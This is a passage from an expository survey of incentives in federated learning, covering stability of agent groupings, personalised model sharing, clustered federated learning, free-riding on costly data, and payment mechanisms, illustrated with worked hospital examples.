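The *price of anarchy* is the total error of the worst stable grouping divided by the lowest possible total error. It is 1.0045 in the example with 1, 8 and 15 records. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that it is at most 9 for any number of agents of any sizes, provided that groupings are individually stable and each agent's error is weighted by its number of records.

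The proof compares the highest error an agent could have in a stable grouping with the lowest it could have in any grouping. The upper limit is $\mu_e/n$, because an agent with a larger error would do better by training alone. The lower limit comes from the error formula, since even the best partners bring some mismatch. In the running example, the limits are as follows.

| Agent | Highest error if stable | Lowest possible error | Ratio at most |
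|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5.5 records | $10/n$ | $5/n$ | 2 |
| Between 1.1 and 5.5 records | $10/n$, so at most 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Fewer than 1.1 records, with partners who hold at least 3.3 | 7.25 | 1 | 7.25 |

This leaves agents with fewer than 1.1 records whose partners hold fewer than 3.3 in total. Such an agent would have a high error training alone, so the right to leave offers little protection, and the proof relies on moves between groups instead. Two of these tiny groups could not both persist, because some agent would want to move and the other group would accept it. A stable grouping therefore contains at most one such group, which adds less than $1.5\mu_e$, or 15, to the total.

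The bound of 9 still holds with this extra amount included if any agent has at least 3.3 records. Such an agent adds at least 3.3 to the lowest possible total, and nine times that is about 30. In a stable grouping the agent adds at most 10, which leaves about 20, more than the tiny group's 15. If no agent has that many records, a grouping with such a tiny group is stable only if it puts all agents in one group, which is then also the best arrangement.

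The true maximum may be well below 9, because the proof assumes that every agent could be at its worst in one grouping and at its best in the other. The bound is still a strong argument for letting agents choose their own groups, because a central planner who always imposed the full group, or always banned sharing, could do worse than the best grouping by an arbitrarily large factor.

It assumes that a stable grouping exists, but not every hedonic game has one. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable grouping exists whenever agents come in only two sizes, and show how to construct it. The grouping they construct is not always core stable, so several agents may still prefer to leave their groups and form a new one together.

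The *price of stability* is a more lenient measure that uses the best stable grouping instead of the worst. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) applies it to agents who choose both their group and how strongly to protect their data. Stronger protection adds noise, so an agent's privacy choice affects its partners' results as well as its own.

### Joining and leaving round after round

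Agents may know more about one another than Donahue and Kleinberg assume. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, study agents who know how their own data compare with the federation's average. There is only one federation, and each agent repeatedly decides whether to be in it. If $k$ agents with $n$ records each take part, agent $i$'s cost is

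$$\frac{a}{kn} + \left|\theta_i - \bar\theta\right|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the agent's true mean, $\bar\theta$ is the participants' average and $a$ is a constant that depends on the learning problem. An agent outside has a cost of $a/n$. These costs come from an upper bound on the loss, so they are not directly comparable with the errors above.

If the true means are evenly spaced, any federation that forms consists of agents with neighbouring means, because an agent whose mean lies between those of two participants also gains by taking part. If neighbouring means are a distance $\Delta$ apart, about $2a/(n\Delta)$ agents take part in equilibrium, as long as there are that many. The federation is smaller when each agent has more records or the means are further apart.

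For example, suppose 20 agents have means 1 unit apart and $a/n$, the cost of training alone, is 7.9. A federation of any 15 neighbours is an equilibrium. Its outermost members stay because their cost is 7.53, and the next agent along stays out because joining would raise its cost to 7.99. The total cost across all 20 agents is 103.4, compared with 107.9 if they all join and 158 if they all train alone.

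It is also an equilibrium for nobody to take part, because the first agent to join has no partners and gains nothing. In a hedonic game, one agent could form a pair with another. When agents separately decide whether to join or leave a single federation, a worthwhile one may never start unless someone coordinates the first few members.

Yi and colleagues prove that the equilibria with participants have the lowest total cost, provided that the means are evenly spaced, all agents have the same number of records and the equilibrium number of participants is unique and odd. Without the last condition, an externality can keep participation too low. If $a/n$ is 7.25 instead, 14 agents take part and the total cost is 99.75. A fifteenth would lower the total to 99.5 but raise its own cost, so it stays out.

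A more important limitation is that "lowest" covers only arrangements with one federation. In the first example, four federations of five neighbours each would have a total cost of 55.6, little more than half the total with a single federation of 15. No agent would want to leave its group of five to join another group or train alone. When agents know who resembles them, allowing several groups can matter much more than finding the best size for one group.

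Yi and colleagues also propose a simple rule for reaching an equilibrium. After each round, the server announces how many agents took part and the average of their means. Each agent then works out whether the opposite choice would have left it better off in that round, and switches if so. If at least one agent participates at the start, the process reaches an equilibrium, or comes within one agent of it, in finite time.

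The process may never settle completely, because everyone switches at once. If 16 neighbours take part in the first example, the two outermost leave. They then see that they would gain by rejoining the other 14, and if they do, the cycle starts again. Letting agents decide one at a time would avoid this. The rule also requires each agent to know its own true mean, which a hospital would have to estimate from its few records.

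### Mixing the shared model with one's own

So far, every member of a group has had to use the same model. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg also let agents tailor their models. With *coarse-grained* federation, each agent takes a weighted average of the shared estimate and its own. With *fine-grained* federation, each agent receives every partner's local estimate and chooses a separate weight for each. Both methods work best if agents know $\mu_e$ and $\sigma^2$ well enough to choose good weights.

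Suppose three hospitals have 30 records each and a fourth has 300. All four have far more than the threshold of 10 records, so with ordinary shared models, training alone is the only stable arrangement. The table shows their errors when each uses the best possible weights.

| Arrangement | Each small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All train alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| All use the same shared model | 1.481 | 0.0966 |
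| Coarse-grained, small hospitals only | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| Coarse-grained, full group | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| Fine-grained, full group | 0.269 | 0.0326 |

Tailoring turns a large loss for every hospital into a gain. An agent can always give the shared estimate a small weight, and Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the best weight is never zero. With coarse-grained federation, every agent therefore prefers the full group to training alone, so the full group is individually stable whatever the agents' sizes.

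The federation of all four hospitals is not core stable here, because the three small hospitals would do slightly better without the large one, with errors of 0.278 instead of 0.280. No small hospital would leave by itself, but all three would gain by leaving together. Once they had left, they would refuse to let the large hospital back in. Total error, weighted by records, would rise from 34.94 to 35, so their departure would be slightly inefficient.

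The small hospitals want to leave because coarse-grained federation lets each of them choose only how much weight to give the shared estimate as a whole. That estimate gives the large hospital ten times the weight of each small one. This suits an average across all patients, but it means a small hospital can't learn from its small partners without accepting ten times as much influence from the large hospital as from each of them. In the full group, a small hospital's best mix puts about 13% of the weight on the large hospital's estimate and 1.3% on each other small hospital's.

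With fine-grained federation, a small hospital can correct this. Its best weights are 81% for its own estimate, 7.5% for the large hospital's and 5.8% for each of the other two. The large hospital has ten times as many records as a small partner but gets only 1.3 times the weight. The extra records make its average more precise, but they don't fix the main problem with using any partner's average, which is that the partner's patients are different.

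The formula for the best weights shows this directly. The weight on partner $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \mu_e/n_k}$$

The sum in the denominator is 1.33 for a small partner and 1.03 for the large one. When partners have very few records, the noise term dominates and a partner's weight is almost proportional to its number of records, but the weights become nearly equal when all partners have many.

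The full group is always core stable under fine-grained federation with optimal weights. An agent can set any partner's weight to zero, so adding a partner never raises the lowest error the agent can achieve. Donahue and Kleinberg find that every agent gives each partner a positive weight and has its lowest error in the full group. Agents therefore agree on who should train with whom, at least while data are free.

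This is a good reason to let agents tailor the shared model before asking them to form groups. Fine-tuning serves the same purpose for neural networks, and it removed nearly all the individual losses in the Reddit experiment with plain averaging. The gains can still be modest, as in the example, where fine-grained federation lowers a small hospital's error by 19% but the large one's by only 2%. This method also requires agents to share their separate estimates with each other or with a server that combines them, which reveals more than an average does.

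### What tailoring cannot fix

Donahue and Kleinberg's weights depend only on the number of records, because their agents do not know which other agents resemble them. If they did, they could do much better by giving more weight to similar partners. Zhao and colleagues analyse one such method, FedKNN, in which each agent pools its data equally with its nearest neighbours, the agents whose best models are closest to its own.

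The method has to balance the number of neighbours against their similarity. A larger circle reduces noise but includes agents who are less alike. If the distance to the $j$-th nearest of $K$ agents is at most proportional to $(j/K)^\beta$, the best number of neighbours is of the order of

$$\frac{K^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}}{(n/\mu_e)^{1/(2\beta+1)}}$$

A higher $\beta$ means close neighbours are more similar. For example, $\beta = 1$ for agents spaced evenly along a line. In that case, with all omitted constants set to 1, a hospital among 1,000 with 25 records each should join a pool of about 73 hospitals, including itself. With 250 records each, the number falls to about 34, because an agent that already has a good estimate should be more selective.

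These circles overlap, so the agents do not form separate groups. Hospital A may train with B, and B with C, without A training with C. Zhao and colleagues point out that running a separate training process for each agent takes a lot of resources, and they leave a more efficient method to future work.

FedKNN also requires information about which agents are neighbours. If agents have to infer this from the same records, Zhao and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can improve on the local error by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many agents. For estimating a mean from normally distributed samples, the worst-case error is at least about 0.35 times $\mu_e/n$, once there are enough agents and records. Tailoring may lower the error by a fixed percentage, as in the example with four hospitals, but a larger federation cannot bring it down to zero.

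The argument compares two possible worlds that are identical except that two agents' true means are swapped. Everyone else's data look the same in both worlds, so only those two agents' own records can help distinguish the worlds. If those records are few and noisy, even data from a million more agents won't be enough to determine which mean belongs to which agent.

How much this matters in practice depends on how large the differences are. Suppose again that 100 hospitals fall into two halves, that each hospital has 25 records, and that the server knows the two true means but not which hospital has which. It assigns each hospital to the mean closer to that hospital's own average. If the averages are normally distributed, the results are as follows.

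| Distance between the two means | Hospitals in the wrong half | Average error after assignment | One model for all | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 35% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 days | 12% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 4 days | Under 0.1% | 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.4 |

The server can identify the two halves almost perfectly when they are far apart. It makes many mistakes when they are very close, but these hardly matter because one model suits everyone. At an intermediate distance of 1.5 days, grouping still beats training alone on average, but about one hospital in eight is put in the wrong group and has an error of 2.25, more than five times its local error. Those hospitals would rather have trained alone, but they can't easily tell that they are in the wrong group.

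### Groups that the server has to discover

Researchers call this problem *clustered* federated learning. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) gives the usual formulation, in which each agent's data come from one of a few distributions and the server must work out which agents belong together before it can train a separate model for each group. Even when the server groups agents correctly, the groups do not all benefit equally. In the analysis of *RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026), how fast a group's model converges depends on the group's share of all the data, so agents in a small group may have to wait longer for a good model.

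Having to discover the groups also adds statistical error. *Range Penalization* (2026) considers models in which some coefficients are common to all agents and others take a few different values. For each coefficient that varies, the paper's lower bound on the error grows with the number of agents rather than only with the number of distinct values, because estimation also requires working out which value belongs to which agent. Clustering does not automatically improve accuracy by more than a constant factor, which is consistent with the result of Zhao and colleagues.

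Real groups are also rarely uniform. Hospitals in one region, for example, may have similar but not identical patients. Yang, Zhu and Lian (2025), in *Robust Clustered Federated Learning for Heterogeneous High-dimensional Data*, warn that methods which assume a group's members are identical can become much less accurate when they put agents in the wrong group. Their method combines clustering with tailoring by assigning each agent to a group but letting it keep its own model, with a penalty for differing from the group's centre.

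A mistaken assignment should do less harm under this method, since the method pulls the agent towards the wrong centre without making the agent adopt it. Yang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true groups under certain conditions, including limits on how much members of a group may differ. The server must still choose the number of groups in advance and decide how strongly to penalise differences.

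### Would the discovered groups hold together?

Clustering methods group agents with similar data, usually without checking whether the agents would agree to the result. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, considers both how to group agents and whether they would accept their groups. A coordinator divides the value each group creates among its members, and agents move to the group where their share is largest. Hasan mainly uses *Nash stability*, a stricter condition than individual stability because a group cannot refuse a newcomer.

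Whether a stable grouping exists depends on how the coordinator divides the value. Hasan gives every pair of agents a score, positive if they help each other and negative if they harm each other. An agent's share is the sum of its scores with the other members of its group. When an agent switches groups, the total of all within-group scores changes by the same amount as its share. Each voluntary move therefore raises this total, and since the number of groupings is finite, the moves eventually stop at a stable one.

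In Donahue and Kleinberg's example with 1, 8 and 15 records, by contrast, an agent benefits from moving, but its move raises the total error. Hasan's scores prevent endless movement, but they guarantee an efficient result only if they accurately reflect the value of whole groups. Pair scores cannot fully express cases where an agent is useful to each of two others separately but adds little when all three train together.

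Hasan tested the approach on five simulated federations, each with four agents who classify CIFAR-10 photographs. With so few agents, Hasan could train a model for each of the 15 possible groups and compare all 15 ways of dividing the agents. Welfare was the value of the models' accuracy minus computing and communication costs.

On average, welfare was 26.4% below the best grouping's when all agents trained together and 2.9% below when each trained alone. In three of the five cases, the best grouping was every agent training alone. In the other two, one pair worked together and the rest trained alone. The agents had between 800 and 3,200 images each, in very different proportions of the ten categories, so the results fit the rule that sharing helps least when agents have plenty of data and differ a lot.

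With pair scores, the agents reached the best grouping in all five cases. When the coordinator divided each group's value equally, three of the five cases had no Nash-stable grouping, and the agents kept cycling through the same groupings. An equal split gives weak agents a reason to join strong ones, who then have a reason to leave.

How well pair scores worked depended on the setting. When Hasan made accuracy less valuable relative to costs, two cases dropped out because one agent was not worth including even alone. In the other three, the best stable grouping had 4% to 23% less welfare than the best grouping overall.

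Similarity was hard to judge here too. Hasan compared two ways of estimating whether a pair of agents would help or harm each other. Training the pair together and measuring the result was right for 27 of 30 pairs. Comparing the directions in which the agents' data would change the model takes much less computation, but it was right for only 18. It wrongly judged the other 12 pairs compatible, so a server that relied on it would tend to form groups that are too large.

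Training a model for every possible group is reliable but soon becomes impractical, since 20 agents could form more than a million groups. Testing only pairs would require 190 training runs, or several times that to average out chance variation, but would miss effects that appear only in larger groups.

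## What changes when supplying data is costly?

In all these groupings, the agents already had their records and contributed them without extra work. But producing data takes work, such as labeling scans, correcting entries or driving test cars, and an agent can choose how much of it to do. An agent may still join a shared model that harms it, but now it may also supply too little data to a model that helps everyone. This second problem is called free-riding, where an agent benefits from others' data while supplying little or none of its own.

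Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analyse free-riding in the simplest setting, where all agents draw their data from the same distribution and one record is as useful as any other. If agent $i$ supplies $m_i$ records at a cost of $c_i$ each, its utility is

$$u_i = a_i - c_i m_i$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy of the model it receives. Accuracy rises with the number of training records, but each further record adds less than the one before.

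### Why only the cheapest agent collects data

An agent that trains alone collects records until the next one would cost more than the added accuracy is worth. Agents with lower costs therefore collect more. In ordinary federated learning, every agent receives a model trained on everyone's records, so the model's accuracy depends only on the total number collected. Once the total reaches the amount an agent would have collected alone, another record is no longer worth its cost to that agent. The agent with the lowest cost is the last to reach this point. It collects as much as it would have alone, and the others collect nothing.

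Suppose four hospitals have the same true mean, so sharing cannot hurt, and the sampling variance is 10, as before. A model trained on $N$ records then has an error of $10/N$. Collecting a record costs Hospital A 0.1 and each of the other three 0.4, in the same units as the error. If accuracy is a constant minus the error, each hospital wants to minimise its "burden", which is its error plus its collection cost.

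Alone, A collects 10 records, because the tenth lowers its error by 0.11 and an eleventh would lower it by only 0.09. The other three hospitals collect 5 each, for a total of 25. If all four used these records to train a shared model, the twenty-fifth would lower the error by less than 0.02, so every hospital would want to collect fewer. The three with high costs would collect nothing, because A would still collect 10 and records beyond the fifth are not worth their cost to the other three.

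| Arrangement | Records | A's burden | Burden of each other hospital | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All train alone | 25 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Everyone receives the full model | 10, all from A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Lowest possible total | 20, all from A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Karimireddy and colleagues call such free-riding catastrophic, because the group ends up with no more data than A would have collected alone. The word describes the amount of data better than the hospitals' welfare, since no hospital does worse than it would alone and the three free-riders do much better. But the group misses the further gain from A's next ten records. An eleventh record would cost A 0.1 and lower the error by 0.09 at each of the four hospitals, or 0.36 in total. A doesn't collect it because A counts only its own gain of 0.09.

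The loss grows with the size of the group. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023) calculate it in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* for agents who all have the same cost $c$. In equilibrium, a group of $K$ agents collects $\sqrt{\mu_e/c}$ records in total, regardless of $K$, but the total burden is lowest when the group collects $\sqrt{K}$ times as many. For example, at a cost of 0.1 per record, a hundred hospitals collect 10 records between them when 100 would be best, and their total burden is 101 instead of 20.

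Ordering A to collect 20 records would not solve the problem, because its burden would rise to 2.5 and it would rather train alone. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* that minimizing the total can conflict with individual rationality when costs are unequal. The other hospitals could compensate A with data. If one of them agrees to supply a single record in return for 12 from A, A's burden is 1.97, slightly less than if it trained alone, and the total falls from 5 to 4.68.

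Free access to the full model also fails when a problem is too expensive for any one agent. Suppose a model with error $e$ is worth $1.5 - e$ to a hospital, or nothing if this is negative. Nobody would train alone, since even A's burden of 2 exceeds 1.5. Together, the hospitals would gain from collecting 20 records, which would create a value of 4 at a cost of 2. But A would have to bear the whole cost, so it collects nothing, and neither does anyone else. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that such problems remain unsolved under ordinary federated learning. This holds if a single agent has the lowest cost. If all four hospitals had A's cost, they could also settle on 2.5 records each, an equilibrium missing from the theorem.

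### Paying with accuracy

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, *accuracy shaping*, ties the quality of an agent's model to what the agent supplies. The server can make a model worse by training it on fewer records or adding noise. It follows a schedule:

- Up to the amount it would collect alone, an agent receives a model trained only on its own records.
- Beyond that, each further record improves the agent's model by slightly more than the record costs, so supplying it is worthwhile.
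- The improvement stops when the agent's model is as good as one trained on everyone's records, which is the best the server can offer.

If all four hospitals have a cost of 0.1 per record, each would collect 10 records alone and get an error of 1. The server promises to lower a hospital's error by just over 0.1 for each record it supplies beyond those 10. At about 18.7 records per hospital, the promised error reaches 0.13, the same as that of a model trained on all 75 records. In equilibrium, every hospital supplies that many and receives this full model, so the server never has to give out the worse models it promises to hospitals that supply less.

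The rule stops free-riding, but it also eliminates the hospitals' gain from sharing. Each hospital now has an error of 0.13 and a collection cost of 1.87, so its burden is 2, the same as if it had trained alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds in general, because their rule turns the whole benefit of sharing into more data. The total burden is 8, compared with 5 under free-riding and a minimum of 4, so the rule is worse than free-riding if only the members' burdens count. It may be justified if people outside the group benefit from a better model, as in their example of companies that develop self-driving cars.

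Members would do better with a minimum contribution. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy consider a rule that gives an agent everyone else's records if it supplies its share of the best total, here 5 records, and nothing otherwise. Each hospital then supplies 5 and has a burden of 1, the lowest possible average. But the rule checks only the number of records, not whether they are real. A hospital that submits 5 fake records receives 15 real ones, discards its fakes and has an error of 0.67 at no cost, while the others average the fakes into their estimates.

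For groups of five or more, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy instead compare each agent's submission with a random sample of the others' records. The agent receives that sample unchanged and the remaining records with added noise, which increases with the difference between the submission's average and the sample's. An agent that submits few records, or invented ones, risks a larger difference and therefore noisier data. In equilibrium, agents report honestly, and their total burden is at most twice the minimum.

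Accuracy shaping also requires the server to know each agent's cost. Otherwise, a low-cost agent can claim a high cost to supply less data. To discourage this, Karimireddy and colleagues' rule for unknown costs gives high-cost agents a worse model than the data would allow. The group may also collect less data than it would if the server knew the costs.

All these rules assume that the agents' data are interchangeable. If the hospitals' true means vary with $\sigma^2 = 1$, a model trained on 18.7 records from each of four hospitals has an error of 0.88 instead of 0.13. The server could not deliver the promised accuracy, and each hospital's burden would be 2.75, above the 2 it would have alone. Comparing submissions also becomes unreliable, because an honest hospital with unusual patients looks like one that makes up its records.

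However, differences between agents make free-riding less attractive. A hospital that relies entirely on 10 records from one other hospital would have an error of 3, with 1 from noise and 2 from the difference between the hospitals' true means. If a record costs it 0.1, it does better by collecting its own.

### When it matters who supplies the data

In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) study agents whose data may be more useful to some agents than to others. Each agent has a target for its model's quality and supplies as little data as it can to reach it. A set of contributions is a *stable equilibrium* if every agent reaches its target and none could supply less and still reach it.

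Such an equilibrium may not exist. For example, suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each need one piece of information. Each can get it from a record of its own or from another hospital's: B can use A's record, C can use B's and A can use C's. If A and B each supply a record, B can rely on A's, so it stops. C had relied on B's and now has to supply its own. A can then rely on C's, so it stops, which leaves B without the information. B starts supplying again, C stops, and A has to resume, which returns them to where they started. No single record satisfies all three hospitals, and whenever two hospitals supply records, one of them can stop.

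The circle depends on agents being unable to contribute a fraction of a record. Blum and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if agents can vary their contributions continuously, each agent's own data always improve its result at some minimum rate, and there is a limit on how fast other agents' data can improve it.

Even then, the agents may collect far more data than necessary. The following example has the same structure as one in Blum and colleagues' proof. One general hospital and 100 specialist clinics each need data worth 10 of their own records. A record from the hospital is worth a tenth as much to each clinic as one of the clinic's own, and a record from any clinic is worth a tenth as much to the hospital as one of the hospital's own. Each clinic's records are useless to the other clinics.

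Everyone's needs are met with the fewest records when the general hospital supplies 100. But the hospital needs only 10 for itself, so it would cut back, and the clinics would have to make up the difference. Their records then help the hospital, which can cut back further. In the only stable equilibrium, the hospital supplies nothing and each clinic supplies 10 records, so the total is 1,000 instead of 100.

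The *price of stability* measures this kind of loss. It is the lowest total cost of any equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost at which all agents could reach their targets. Unlike the price of anarchy, it excludes losses that agents could avoid by coordinating on a better equilibrium. In the clinic example, the price of stability is 10. Blum and colleagues prove that it can grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of agents.

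They also identify cases without loss. If benefits are linear and mutual, as in this example, and all agents have the same target, an optimal equilibrium in which every agent supplies something also has the lowest possible total. Every agent has to supply something if one of its own records is worth more to it than one record from each of the others combined. The example doesn't meet this condition, because one record from each clinic is worth as much to the general hospital as 10 of its own. Differences between agents can therefore reduce free-riding by making it harder to rely on others' data.

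Blum and colleagues also tested how an agent would fare under FedAvg if it contributed less data than the others. Four agents each had 1,600 training images of handwritten letters and wanted a model with 70% accuracy on their own data. When they all used all their images, every agent reached the target by the tenth pass through the data in all 100 runs. When one randomly chosen agent used only a quarter of its images, it still succeeded 94% of the time, although no agent training alone could reach the target with even half of its images. Under a method that requires smaller contributions from agents that have already reached their targets, the agent using a quarter of its images succeeded only 45% of the time. FedAvg gave these agents a reason to use less data, but the experiment did not test what would happen if they all did so at once.

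### Two records or 149

Procaccia and colleagues, whose two-writer experiment measured how much the source of the data matters, also developed a theory of what data agents would supply. Each agent wants a model whose error on its own distribution is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Reaching this target is worth 1 to the agent, and missing it is worth 0. Each record costs the agent $c_i$. Reaching the target alone would be worth the cost for every agent, so each one looks for the least costly way to reach it given what the others supply.

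Most agents would see some value in a result that just misses their target. Procaccia and colleagues reply that an agent with smoother preferences also stops adding data when more accuracy is no longer worth its cost, and that the target can represent this point. This works for a given situation, but if the agent's costs changed, the stopping point would move while the target $\varepsilon$ stayed fixed.

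The main example has two agents, Alice and Bob, who might each run a hospital, and only two types of patient. The first type makes up $1-2\varepsilon$ of Alice's patients and $2\varepsilon$ of Bob's, and the second type makes up the rest. A model trained on only one type may be wrong about the other, and even the rare type is common enough to push the error above $\varepsilon$, so Alice and Bob both need training data that include both types.

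If Alice and Bob each supply one record, they get both types with probability at least $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 96%, which is enough if they require 95% confidence. If Bob supplies nothing, Alice needs 149 records to be 95% sure of including her rare type. This number grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, reaching 1,497 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If Alice supplies 149 records, Bob has no reason to add any, and she cannot cut back without missing her target. If each supplies one record, neither can drop to zero. The price of stability in this example is therefore 1, and Alice and Bob only need a way to agree on the better equilibrium.

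In a second example, agreeing on the best equilibrium is not enough. Alice now sees $1/(2\varepsilon)$ equally common types of patient, at most one of which is an exception to the usual rule. A rare type that makes up only $\varepsilon$ of Bob's patients reveals whether there is an exception, but not which type it is. Because this type is so rare, Bob reaches his target without any data and supplies nothing in any equilibrium. Alice must then sample every one of her types to rule out an exception. If Bob supplied enough records to include a patient of the rare type, Alice would need only enough records to find the exception, if there was one.

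As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the price of stability in this example grows without limit, but very slowly, in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At 95% confidence, involving Bob saves no records when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Even when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the best equilibrium takes only about 1.8 times as many records as necessary. At realistic error levels, settling on the wrong equilibrium, as in the example with 149 records, could waste far more records.

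### A planner's approximate answer

A planner who tells each agent how much to supply could avoid both problems, but would first have to find a low-cost allocation. Procaccia and colleagues prove that checking whether a given number of records is enough is NP-hard even for a single agent. A fast method for every case would therefore also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof uses *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. Each record rules out the candidate models that get it wrong, so choosing the fewest records that rule out every wrong model is the same problem.

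The proof applies only if the agent accepts a tiny chance of success, because random sampling has to produce exactly the right records. It therefore does not show that the problem is hard at 95% confidence.

An approximate answer is easier to find. Take two candidate models that disagree on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of some agent's cases. To tell them apart, the pooled records must include at least one case on which they disagree. If $d_i$ is the probability that a random record from agent $i$ is such a case, the probability of having none is the product of $(1-d_i)^{m_i}$ over all agents. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the requirement becomes

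$$\sum_i m_i \log\frac{1}{1-d_i} \ge \log\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models. Minimising the total cost under constraints of this form is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly. In the first example with Alice and Bob, there are four candidate models, one for each way of labelling the two types. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, the program assigns each of them about 1.1 records, or 2 after rounding up. That is twice the minimum but far fewer than 149.

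In general, the program's cost is at most $1 + \log|\mathcal{H}|/\log(1/\delta)$ times the minimum. In tests on handwritten characters with between 5 and 50 candidate models, it used 1.7 to 4.2 times as many records as necessary. The guarantee is much weaker for model families with infinitely many candidates, such as neural networks, because it worsens with the square of the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility.

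### Who pays for the records?

The planner needs to know how often each pair of models disagrees on each agent's cases. It has to rely on the agents for this information, and they might misreport it to get less work. Procaccia and colleagues remove this temptation with a *pay-what-you-contribute* rule, under which agent $i$ receives

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i$$

The first term refunds the agent's cost of supplying records, and $C_i$ is a constant, so the agent's utility is $1 + C_i$ if it reaches its target and $C_i$ if it does not, however much it supplies. If the agent reports honestly, the planner's allocation is sure to meet its target, so it cannot gain by lying, which makes the rule *strategyproof*.

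Someone has to fund the refunds. If each record costs 0.005, Alice and Bob each receive 0.01 for their two records. The planner can recover this by charging each a flat fee of 0.01 ($C_i = -0.01$). Each then has a utility of 0.99, compared with 0.255 from training alone. But an agent's fee must not depend on its own report, so the fees may not add up to the refunds. An agent would also refuse to take part if its fee exceeded what it would spend on its own. An outside source, such as a public body or the model's users, has to cover any shortfall.

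Procaccia and colleagues would have preferred a rule that needs no outside money, but they prove that the options are limited. Suppose there are two agents, the allocation method leaves some slack, as theirs does, and an agent's report can affect its payment only by changing the allocation. Any strategyproof rule must then refund each record at cost, apart from a constant. VCG payments also induce honesty, but they require the exact optimum.

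The rule still assumes that the planner knows the cost of a record and can check that agents supply what it asks for. Without that check, an agent could invent its records and keep the refund. Procaccia and colleagues suggest verifying contributions with cryptographic proofs or auditable records.

### Too much sharing or too little?

These theories of costly data leave out the harm from conflicting data. Karimireddy and colleagues and Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy assume that all agents have the same data distribution, while Blum and colleagues and Procaccia and colleagues assume that more data never make any agent's model worse. Donahue and Kleinberg allow for such harm but treat data as free. A real group could face either problem. Rewarding agents for supplying more data helps when useful data are scarce, but when data conflict, it can make a harmful shared model worse.

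A hospital may hold back records because it gets a good model without them, or because the shared model is no use to it. To help tell which problem a group has, an observer can compare the shared and local models on fresh data from each agent, then add a few records from one agent and measure how the others' errors change. Alkarmi and colleagues define an agent's *net outgoing externality* as the total effect of a small increase in its contribution on the other agents' accuracy. It is positive if the added data help the others on balance and negative if they do harm.

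The table applies both tests to three hospitals in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| | 2 records each | 25 records each |
|---|---|---|
| Error with local training | 5 | 0.4 |
| Error with the shared model | 2.33 | 0.8 |
| Effect of one more record on its owner's error | −0.415 | −0.019 |
| Effect on each of the other two hospitals | −0.129 | +0.007 |

With 2 records each, the shared model is much better than local training, and another record would lower the three hospitals' total error by 0.67. If that record costs 0.5, a hospital will not collect it, because its own error would fall by only 0.415. The group therefore supplies too little data. With 25 records each, the group shares too much, because every hospital would do better alone and another record from one would make the shared model slightly worse for the other two.

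The second test can mislead if used without the first. With 5 records each, the hospitals still gain from sharing, but one extra record from a single hospital would raise each of the others' errors by 0.003 because it would give that hospital more weight in the estimate. The group should keep sharing, but it has no reason to pay one member for extra records. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the effects of participation are not always in the same direction, so an observer should repeat the tests as the group or its data grow.

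Agents whose data conflict with the group's want to leave the group because the shared model is worse than their own, while free-riders are happy to stay. An agent that supplies most of the data may also want to leave, even if the model is good. If Hospital A had to collect 20 records for the group, its error would be 0.5, half of what it would be alone, but it would still leave because of the cost of collecting them.

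## Can payments make the efficient arrangement worth joining?

Three hospitals with 2, 8 and 20 records have the lowest total error when they all share a model. Compared with training alone, the smallest hospital's error falls by 3.28, while the others' errors rise by only 0.07 and 0.02. If the smallest hospital paid each of the others the equivalent of 0.1 in error, all three would be better off than training alone.

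This assumes that money can make up for error, and at the same rate for every hospital. Most payment schemes assume so, and treat an agent as minimising its loss plus whatever it pays. The harder problem is setting the amounts, because they depend on errors that nobody observes directly, and each hospital would like the others to pay more. Economists call a set of rules for such a situation a *mechanism*. Besides efficiency and voluntary participation, Zhang and colleagues ask two things of one for federated learning:

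- **Faithful implementation.** No agent gains by departing from the training procedure, for example by sending false updates.
- **Budget balance.** The agents' payments to the server add up to zero or more, so nobody has to put in outside money.

### Inflated updates

An agent can stay in the federation and still pull the model towards itself by multiplying every update it sends by some factor $\gamma > 1$. If the others are honest, this has the same effect as raising the agent's weight from $p_k$ to

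$$\frac{\gamma p_k}{1 + (\gamma-1)p_k}$$

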